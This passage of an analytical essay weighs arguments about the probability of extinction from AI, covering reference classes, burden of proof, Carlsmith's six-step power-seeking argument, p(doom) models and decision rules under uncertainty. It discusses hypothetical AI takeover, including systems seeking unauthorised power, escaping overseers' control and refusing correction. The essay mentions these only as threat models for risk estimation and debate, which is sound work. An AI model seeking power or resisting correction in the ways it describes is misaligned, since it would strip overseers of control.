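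However, they are probably not independent. Rapid progress would make AI less likely to stall and would leave less time to solve alignment. Some of the reasons for dismissing the risk also describe bad futures. The post cites a British poll in which 61% of the people who put the risk from AI below 1% gave as their reason that something else would destroy civilisation first.

Both sides can always add more stories, so longer lists will not decide between them, but evidence about the shared premises could. For example, researchers can check whether systems that different companies trained in different ways keep seeking access or resources that nobody gave them. If they do, the tendency is probably general, but probably not if it disappears after a change in training. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from more than one company, which slightly favours the pessimists, though the tests had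 asked those models to break into computers.

It would also help to know whether control gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Mowshowitz expects safety methods that work on today's systems to stop working at the worst possible time, whereas many optimists expect them to carry over. Researchers can test this by having weaker models or less expert people supervise stronger models and measuring how often the supervisors miss something. If supervision worked about as well across a wide range of gaps, that would be good evidence for the optimists, but it would leave some doubt about systems far more capable than any person, because nobody can run the test on those yet.

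### Past inventions and extinct relatives

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. Alexander offered two classes for AI. By his count, there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. But there have been about a dozen occasions when a species on the human family tree produced a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. According to Alexander, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100%. He believed neither figure and used them to show how easily people can find a class that suits them, which LessWrong users call "reference class tennis".

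Even if both counts are right, neither supports a probability of 0% or 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a rule, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that after n successes in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 harmless inventions, the chance that the next is also harmless is 101/102, which leaves about a 1% chance of disaster. After a dozen fatal successions, the chance that the next is also fatal is 13/14, or about 93%. Laplace's rule depends on the principle of indifference too, because it treats every possible underlying rate as equally likely at the start. The result also depends on what counts as a major invention, since counting a thousand harmless ones instead of 100 lowers the chance of disaster to about 0.1%.

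Most of the hundred inventions could not have killed everybody even if people had wanted them to. Including the plough and the telephone makes the record look longer but provides little evidence about dangerous technology. Counting only the inventions that might conceivably end humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, leaves a handful of cases, all less than a century old. With two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next one is fatal, which mainly reflects how little anyone knows. Mowshowitz objects that past inventions were all tools, and he does not expect AI to remain only a tool.

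The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because only survivors can compile it. Suppose each of the hundred inventions had a 5% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would then have had less than a 1% chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would see a record of a hundred inventions and no extinctions, just as they would if the inventions had been perfectly safe.

Humanity's survival can still be evidence about how dangerous inventions are. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he is right to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, the fact that people are still here may support the view that inventions are fairly safe. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies.

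One can partly avoid the problem by looking at disasters that left plenty of survivors. If inventions often came close to ending humanity, many should have killed a tenth or a half of the world's people, but very few have. The diseases that Europeans carried across the Atlantic in ocean-going ships may have killed about a tenth of humanity in the century after 1492, and the Second World War killed about 3%. This is some reason to think the risk from an ordinary invention is low. This evidence is less useful if a fatal AI disaster would come without a smaller one first as a warning, as Yudkowsky fears.

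The claim about human ancestors is mostly inaccurate. No species created its successor the way engineers create an AI. In some cases a whole population may have changed gradually into the next species, so neither species wiped out the other. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of East Africa for almost half a million years. *Homo erectus* survived on Java until a little over 100,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa but probably before *Homo sapiens* reached the island. The Neanderthals are Alexander's best case, since they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. But their brains were about as large as ours, researchers still argue over why they disappeared, and they interbred with modern humans, which is why most people outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA.

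Every other human species is extinct, but a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years, and most of these would probably have died out by now even without a cleverer rival. Alexander's choice of cases also guarantees the result, because nobody describes one species as having succeeded another if the older one is still around. The 100% figure is therefore almost as uninformative as the 0% figure, which is guaranteed because the people counting are alive.

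### What makes one class better than another?

A good reference class shares the features of the new case that cause the outcome. Past inventions resemble AI in that people design them, sell them, and can repair or abandon them. Rival species resemble advanced AI if it acts for itself and competes with people for resources. A class should also contain enough cases to estimate a rate, and forecasters should choose it before looking at how those cases turned out.

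Animals that met humans make a better reference class than human ancestors, because there are many more of them and their fates varied. North America lost about 70% of its large-mammal genera around the time people spread across it, though the climate was changing too. Most small mammals survived, and rats have benefited greatly from humans. This class suggests that meeting a more capable species is dangerous but often survivable, and that the outcome depends largely on what the newcomers want and what is in their way. It is relevant to AI only if AI will be a newcomer of that kind.

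Someone who cannot decide between reference classes can take a weighted average of them. With 90% of the weight on the inventions and 10% on the extinct ancestors, the figures from Laplace's rule give a chance of extinction of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the ancestors, and reducing their weight to 1% lowers the result to about 2%. Choosing the weight requires a judgment about how likely AI is to behave like a rival species rather than a tool, which nobody can make just by counting past cases.

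## Who has to prove what

When past cases cannot show how likely a disaster is, people often argue about who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and what to assume if they do not. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant goes free if the evidence falls short. Many people who are not worried about AI think the burden falls on those who warn of extinction. They argue that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and that a society that had to disprove every imagined catastrophe before acting would never build anything.

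According to the summary in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen thinks people worried about AI risk "need to make a more convincing case" and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

The starting assumption matters most when evidence is scarce. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed that some people seem to start with a probability of AI catastrophe near 50% and wait for evidence to lower it. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and need arguments to raise it. On climate change, both groups would have plenty of data to bring their estimates together. The arguments about AI don't change anyone's estimate very much, so people tend to finish near where they started.

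Garfinkel also suspects that people worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a new danger might give it a 10% chance of happening, and be 90% sure that a clearer view would make them less worried. That clearer view isn't available for AI, so they stay worried. Lowering the estimate in advance would still be a mistake. If further study has a 90% chance of cutting it to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, the average is still 10%.

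### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023 Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he wanted to see a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort", working towards the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. A formal model derives its result from stated assumptions, usually with equations, and calibrating it means choosing its numbers to fit observations.

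Cowen had asked GPT-4 for the leading example of such a paper. It named a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he took to mean that no such paper existed. He had also asked several people who ought to know, and one answered "zero". If the chance of extinction is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and people who think the world is at stake should be obsessed with doing so. He asked young readers what they would infer from such a gap in a less emotional field. He added that none of this meant the claims of extreme risk were wrong.

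Ngo agreed that people working on alignment had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case, though one of his own was under review. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He meant his paper to establish power-seeking AI as "a credible scientific hypothesis". He thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority, whether they put the probability at 10% or 90%.

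The missing paper is evidence against the danger only to the extent that a real danger would have led someone to publish one. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody would have published such a paper by 2023 if the danger was real, and a 30% chance if it was not, since people also model dangers that turn out to be imaginary. The absence of a paper then lowers Alexander's 33% to about 26%. It would fall much further only if a real danger would almost certainly have led to a paper. Few people worked on the subject, and most of them wrote for one another on forums, which could also explain the absence.

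In his EconTalk interview a month later, Cowen contrasted AI with COVID and climate change, where people can look at models and test them against data. An epidemic model depends heavily on how many people each patient infects, which researchers can estimate within weeks of an outbreak. Nobody can yet measure how often a system far more capable than its overseers would escape their control. A model of AI takeover would have to assume that rate, and its result would depend mostly on the assumption. A written model would still be useful because it would make the assumptions easier to find and criticise.

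Cowen had no such model for his own forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He could reply that he was not asking anyone to stop doing anything, but that assumes the burden of proof is on whoever proposes a restriction, which is the point in dispute.

### Long arguments

Cowen has more reason to distrust the "nine-part argument" when its steps are weaker. The chance that nine independent steps all hold is 39% if each has a 90% chance of holding, but only about 0.2% if each has a 50% chance.

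The best-known argument of this kind has six steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that all of the following will be true by 2070:

1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
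4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage, on the order of $1 trillion.
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first three steps probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones held. Multiplied together, these come to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have given the last three steps a combined chance of about a quarter. By May 2022 he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Cowen had looked at three papers, including this report, and found them "not close to counting".

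Small changes in the probability of each step can produce a change of this size. If all six steps were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 61% for a total of 5%, and about 68% for a total of 10%. Hardly anyone can tell 61% confidence from 68%. Carlsmith called his figures unstable and asked readers to hold them "very lightly".

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is if the steps are treated as independent, because they are usually related. If two steps have a 50% chance each, but the second is 95% likely once the first has happened, the chance of both is about 48%, not 25%. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, but he warned that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. To judge the fifth step, a reader has to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth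 of damage by seeking power, and then ask whether people could still stop them.

The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything 98% likely. Someone who would give a single step 90% might also give 90% to each of its three parts if asked about them separately, which multiplies to only 73%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated his argument both with fewer steps and in an optimistic form, and tried to keep his figures consistent. He noted that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

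The same outcome may also come about in other ways. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second step. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though he said he would be a lot less worried if one of the steps proved false.

Arguments for safety also have several steps. If people build systems far more capable than themselves, a good outcome may require that researchers find a reliable way to align them, that every leading developer uses it, that nobody steals or copies an unsafe system, and that the method keeps working as the systems improve. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of safety is 66%. Which side's argument needs more steps depends largely on whether one uncontrolled system would be enough to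 cause disaster. If people and other AI systems could contain it, a disaster would require many things to go wrong together. Otherwise, developers would have to succeed every time.

In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and argued that the average of such estimates is misleading. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The average product is about 6%, but in the typical case, with two steps of each kind, it is 0.8%. So a person can think the risk is probably very small and still have an average estimate several times higher. Someone who chooses precautions by their average results should use the higher figure, because it includes the less likely cases in which the danger is great.

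Carlsmith shared some of Cowen's unease. His own picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he knew that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already worried. He still thought we could do better than "brute agnosticism", because people who care about the future are betting on it whether or not they make forecasts.

### "No evidence"

In his first reply to Cowen, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the demand for proof with what he remembered of the early days of COVID. When somebody worried that the new coronavirus could spread from person to person, doctors would search the literature, find no studies of it, and say there was no evidence that it could. If someone asked for evidence that it could not, they would answer that they needed none, because that was the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until somebody disproves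 it. He wrote that they opposed quarantines on that basis.

This is a caricature, but it has a basis in fact. On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. Six days later China confirmed that it was happening. The statement accurately reported a short investigation, but anyone who took it as a reason for calm was misled.

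*What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence* (Sotala, 2013) described the same confusion years earlier. A scientist who says there is no scientific evidence for a new diet often means that it might work but nobody has tested it properly. Many listeners take this to mean that the diet does not work.

How much we can learn from an absence of evidence depends on how well people have searched for it. Suppose a person thinks a claim is 50% likely, and researchers then run a study that would detect a real effect nine times out of ten and would never report a false one. If they find nothing, the probability should fall to 9%. If the study would have detected a real effect only one time in ten, the probability should fall only to 47%. If nobody has looked, it should stay at 50%. When nobody has looked, Alexander would use a base rate if he had one. For instance, he doubts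 that an untested drug cures cancer, because most things do not.

The safety record of AI so far resembles the weak study. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal pointed out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But that estimate would describe current technology, and the worry is about later systems. Testing current models for unwanted behaviour is a better way to look for evidence of risk, though it also cannot cover systems that do not exist yet.

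### Safety arguments that may be wrong

Sceptics can also make a positive case that a disaster is extremely unlikely, as physicists did when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why such an estimate can be too low even if the argument for it looks sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

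P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported estimate.

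The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. People can also make mistakes when applying a correct theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

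At an Oxford conference, the physicist Mangano spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No single argument is reliable enough to support such a number, but a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists had a second argument because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural experiment for AI.

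The correction moves very low and very high estimates towards the middle and changes moderate ones little. Take someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.01%, allows a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case. Their overall figure should be about 0.5%, fifty times higher. Someone at 95% who allows a 10% chance of being wrong, with a 5% risk in that case, should come down to about 86%.

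It is also least useful against a real agnostic. It requires a figure for the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have an accurate one. But anyone who calls the risk "distant" is claiming that it is low, so they have to consider how likely they are to be mistaken.

### Which mistake is worse

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He took an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real heart attack would be so bad, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse. Price thought that wrongly dismissing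 a danger of extinction would be by far the worse mistake, so he put the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss it.

The reasoning behind both examples is that a precaution that costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L is worth taking, on average, when the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. A $500 test that would prevent a $500,000 loss is worth doing for any patient with more than a 0.1% chance of needing it.

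Under this rule, the burden of proof for AI risk depends on the cost of each proposal. Funding more research is cheap, so Ngo needs only a credible hypothesis. Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium would cost a great deal and might fail, so he needs much stronger evidence.

Price went further and suggested a safety standard based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. Probably no one could demonstrate such safety in advance for a new technology, so in practice the standard might rule AI out altogether. Price considered the objection that fear of tiny probabilities would forbid almost anything, and replied that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply will not satisfy Cowen, who doubts that those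 probabilities have any basis.

Laws differ on who bears the burden of proof. An American drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. For most industrial chemicals already in use, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden on the government. In 1991 a court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos because the regulator had not met the Act's standard, although by then it was well established that asbestos causes cancer. Which model suits AI depends partly on whether one sees a new system as a product that its maker should test or sees building it as an activity that people are free to pursue.

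### Narayanan and Kapoor on public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed later version of the view that people worried about AI must make the case. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They largely agreed with Alexander that people can estimate the chance of unique events, but objected to governments using such estimates for extinction from AI. They argued that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

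They considered three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **From past cases.** Insurers can do this because they have records of many similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI.
- **From a theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size, frequency and damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
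- **From a forecaster's judgment.** Without past cases or a theory to support them, they called these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good record on other questions does not solve the third problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, sometimes enormously. They calculated that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first scoring better under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They also suspected that estimates of AI risk run too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because a high figure has become a sign of commitment among people who work on safety. They deliberately left aside reasons why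 estimates might be too low, arguing that high estimates are the ones that need defending because advocates use them to justify restrictions.

They advised governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They thought forecasts of AI's measurable progress and economic effects could be useful. But they said governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they considered unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

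Aryeh Englander, a reader, commented on the essay when the newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil. He asked how the authors could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. He also suggested that a policy should do well whether the risk is high or negligible. Both points seem right. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is a forecast about an unprecedented situation, although the authors promised to argue for it in a later essay.

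Another reader took the scepticism further, arguing that AI differs from asteroids. An asteroid would arrive whatever people did, so one can estimate the danger first and then decide on a defence. AI has no comparable baseline without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of making them useful. Anyone estimating the risk from AI therefore has to specify how much safety work they are assuming, or the estimate will be of little use in deciding whether to do more.

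Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people keep track of who has been right about AI progress, and that this complements scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted much of that for short-term progress, so the dispute is over whether stating probabilities helps with extinction risk. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That charge is too broad, because they accept that a person can have a probability for a unique event and deny only that a government can justify using one.

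Their essay is a good answer to any official who quotes 10% as if it were a measurement. It works less well as an argument against restrictions, because a government cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. By the rule above, a government that turns down a precaution is acting as though the chance of the loss were below C/L, even if nobody has stated a number. If it lets companies go ahead, people who reasonably think the danger is high also have to live with a policy based on a belief they reject.

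### Models since 2023

Economists have since produced formal models that include extinction from AI. In Growiec and Prettner (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)*, "p(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe. Their April 2026 version thanks two anonymous reviewers and a journal editor, so it has been through at least some refereeing. The authors assign a probability to each of four events:

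- p₁: AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂: that AI takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it will not accept correction when they later prove harmful.

Each probability assumes that the events needed for it have already happened. There are two routes to disaster, so

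p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four have a probability of 50%, the first route has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The table gives four of their illustrations.

| Their label | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
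| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |

The 19% comes from Alexander's 50% rule, not from radical agnosticism as Cowen meant it, and it changes with how one divides up the problem. Adding a fifth uncertain step to both routes, such as whether a takeover by a badly aligned AI would end in catastrophe, would halve it to about 9%.

The inputs don't come from data either. Growiec and Prettner chose them to match totals that well-known people had already given, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, and they decline to predict which is right. They ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it. They conclude that even a low risk justifies large spending on safety. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, objected that the conclusions of an earlier version depended on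 unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future. Charles Jones, whose work Growiec and Prettner build on, also takes the probability of extinction as an input when asking whether to adopt AI.

These papers meet only part of Cowen's request. They contain equations, and Growiec and Prettner's has been peer reviewed, but Cowen wanted a model that would show the risk to be high, and these papers take the risk as an input. Meeting the full request would require evidence for numbers like p₂ and p₃ that did not come from asking people what they believed. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four numbers.

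## What to do when the probabilities are unknown

A government that weighs the cost of a precaution against the size of a possible loss still needs some idea of how likely the loss is, and a radical agnostic declines to give one. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing without probabilities. If any of these rules supported going ahead with AI when the probability of catastrophe is unknown, Cowen could recommend doing so without estimating that probability.

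### Five rules and one table

Most of these rules require a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a value for each combination. The values below are illustrative, and higher is better. "Proceed" means developing AI as fast as companies can, and "slow" means taking some extra years to do so.

| | AI is safe by default | AI is not safe by default |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
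| Slow | 80 | 60 |

If AI is safe anyway, slowing costs 20 because the benefits arrive later. If it is not, the extra years give researchers time to prevent a disaster. The rules are these:

- Equal weights: treat every state as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average. This is the principle of indifference applied to decisions.
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
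- Minimax regret: for each state, work out how far each option falls short of the best one could have done. Choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Hurwicz's rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: take a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. The weight on the best outcome measures the chooser's optimism.
- Bewley's rule, after the economist Truman Bewley: keep the status quo unless a change would be better on every probability one is prepared to admit.

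Slowing is the better choice under equal weights, with an average of 70 against −450 for proceeding, and under maximin, because its worst outcome is 60 against −1,000. It is also better under minimax regret, because the most a chooser can lose by slowing instead of proceeding is 20, if AI is safe, and the most they can lose by proceeding instead of slowing is 1,060, if it is not. Under Hurwicz's rule, proceeding is better only if the chooser puts more than about 98% of the weight on each option's best outcome.

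Cowen's appeal to a self-confident civilisation resembles a very high weight of that kind. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, he suggested as a reason for optimism that believing pessimistic views may make them more likely to come true. This is plausible for an economy, because confident people invest and investment produces growth, but confidence does not make an AI system more likely to do what its operators intend.

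Someone who does have a probability can compare the options directly. If p is the chance that AI is not safe by default, proceeding is better on average when

100(1 − p) − 1,000p > 80(1 − p) + 60p,

which means that p is below 20/1,080, or about 1.9%. On these values, a person who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% would proceed, and one who accepted Aschenbrenner's 5% would slow down. The threshold depends on the values, of course. If slowing were worth only 20 when AI is safe, because it gave up most of the benefits, the threshold would rise to 7% and Aschenbrenner's figure would favour proceeding.

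So far, ignorance seems to favour caution. The law professor Matthew Tokson applies that conclusion to policy in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that governments have long regulated risks they could not quantify, and that maximin justifies regulating a new technology that carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe. But he relies on AI researchers' estimates to show that the risk is more than trivial, so he is not really choosing in ignorance. He also treats regulation as the safe option and does not discuss any catastrophe it might lead to.

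### A hostile rival

Cowen would object that the table leaves out China. Suppose there is a third state, in which AI is safe but a hostile rival overtakes whoever slows down. In that state, proceeding is worth 100 and slowing down is worth −1,000.

| Rule | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Slow (70 against −450) | Proceed (−267 against −287) |
| Maximin | Slow (60 against −1,000) | Tie (both −1,000) |
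| Minimax regret | Slow (20 against 1,060) | Proceed (1,060 against 1,100) |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on the best outcome | Slow (70 against −450) | Proceed (−450 against −460) |

The advice differs between the two columns of results because someone added another possibility and decided how bad it would be, not because anyone learned more about the safety of AI. Raising the value of being overtaken only from −1,000 to −900 makes slowing the best choice again under all four rules. Most people would presumably survive being overtaken, so even −900 may be too low, although a rival in a hurry could also build unsafe AI.

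The result under equal weights also depends on how finely one divides the states. Splitting "not safe" into a sudden disaster and a gradual one, with the same values for each, gives slowing an average of −200 and proceeding an average of −450. Splitting a state makes no difference under maximin or minimax regret, but both rules give a far-fetched state as much influence as a likely one, so a person who dislikes an option can defeat it by imagining a bad enough outcome for it.

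Given probabilities, proceeding is better on average unless the chance that AI is unsafe is more than about 1.9 percentage points higher than the chance of being overtaken. The choice therefore depends mainly on which danger is more likely, and a thorough agnostic has no opinion about that.

The choice does not require a probability if slowing down would not prevent the disaster. Slowing down would then also be worth −1,000 if AI is unsafe, so in the original two-state table, proceeding is better if AI is safe and no worse if it is unsafe. Decision theorists say that proceeding dominates slowing down, and none of these rules would favour slowing down. The no-stasis premise would help Cowen most if it meant that slowing down would not prevent the disaster, but that is a claim about what companies and governments can achieve, and it would need evidence.

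All of these rules assume that people can list the possible states. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, and that probabilities then lose much of their meaning. It proposes a structured exercise in which people invent plausible catastrophes, analysts estimate the losses and probabilities, and both steps are repeated. Cowen would expect such an exercise to make its participants too gloomy. But without some list of outcomes, none of these rules can favour any option, including going ahead.

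### What counts as the status quo

Bewley's rule is for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. Suppose someone puts the probability of the danger between 1% and 40%. In the two-state table, proceeding is worth 89 and slowing 79.8 if the probability is 1%. If it is 40%, proceeding is worth −340 and slowing 72. Neither option is better across the whole range, so under Bewley's rule the person should keep the status quo.

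But two people with the same beliefs and values can get opposite advice if they describe the status quo differently. If it is a world in which companies train larger models every year, slowing down is the change, and companies should carry on until the whole range lies above 1.9%. If it is a world without machines more capable than people, building them is the change, and nobody should do it until the whole range lies below 1.9%.

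Cowen's post offers some support for the first description, since he says that society has already taken the plunge, but his claim that the old stability is ending suggests a different one. If nobody can keep the present as it is, the rule needs a default other than the status quo in the ordinary sense. One candidate is whatever happens if governments pass no new laws. That default is easy to identify, but the absence of new laws gives no reason to think that the resulting path is safe.

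The choice of baseline also affects people who don't know Bewley's work. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on the finding that people dislike losses much more than they like equal gains. They therefore guard against anything that would make things worse than they are now, and pay less attention to improvements they will miss. They see a death caused by an AI system as a loss, but a death from a disease that AI might have cured as part of ordinary life, even though someone dies in both cases.

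A more permissive rule allows any option unless a single alternative does better on every admissible probability. For someone with the range of 1% to 40%, it allows both going ahead and slowing down. The rule would therefore make going ahead defensible, but it would not support Cowen's view that people who want to slow down are making a mistake.

### The precautionary principle

In environmental policy, the precautionary principle supports acting before the evidence is conclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, calls for precautions even when cause and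 effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is a reply to anyone who would do nothing about AI until the danger is certain, but it doesn't specify what to do. To get more definite advice, some philosophers have identified precaution with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. As a general rule, this is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that gives 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, with one that gives 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the state in which it does better has only a 1% chance.

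The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the principle. Gardiner (2004) applied it to climate change, using conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin in his theory of justice:

1. People do not know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
2. They care little for what they might gain by taking the risk.
3. The risky options have outcomes they cannot accept.

A later version adds that the threat must be realistic. Gardiner thought climate change plausibly met the conditions. The estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world output, which he considered small next to a possible catastrophe. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that such a loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

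Cowen's radical agnosticism, if correct, would satisfy the first condition, and human extinction satisfies the third. As for whether the threat is realistic, Hopster notes that all writers on the subject seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. A thorough agnostic has no grounds for calling loss of control a fantasy. The philosopher David Resnik suggested judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and whether the explanation is coherent, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it very improbable. Ngo claimed roughly this status for power-seeking AI when he called it a credible hypothesis.

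The second condition is the hard one. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, and nobody could say they cared little about that. If the benefits turn out to be mostly cheaper services and faster software, a delay looks more like Schelling's two years. The cautious option must also guarantee something people can accept, and Cowen denies that it does in his argument about China. The restricted principle is therefore a clear guide where caution sacrifices little, but the dispute over AI is largely about how much caution would sacrifice.

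Some critics doubt that the restriction captures what careful people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that ranking such practices as weaker or stronger makes little sense.

It can even be unclear which option is the cautious one. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. In this illustration, the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals has a value of −5.

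| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

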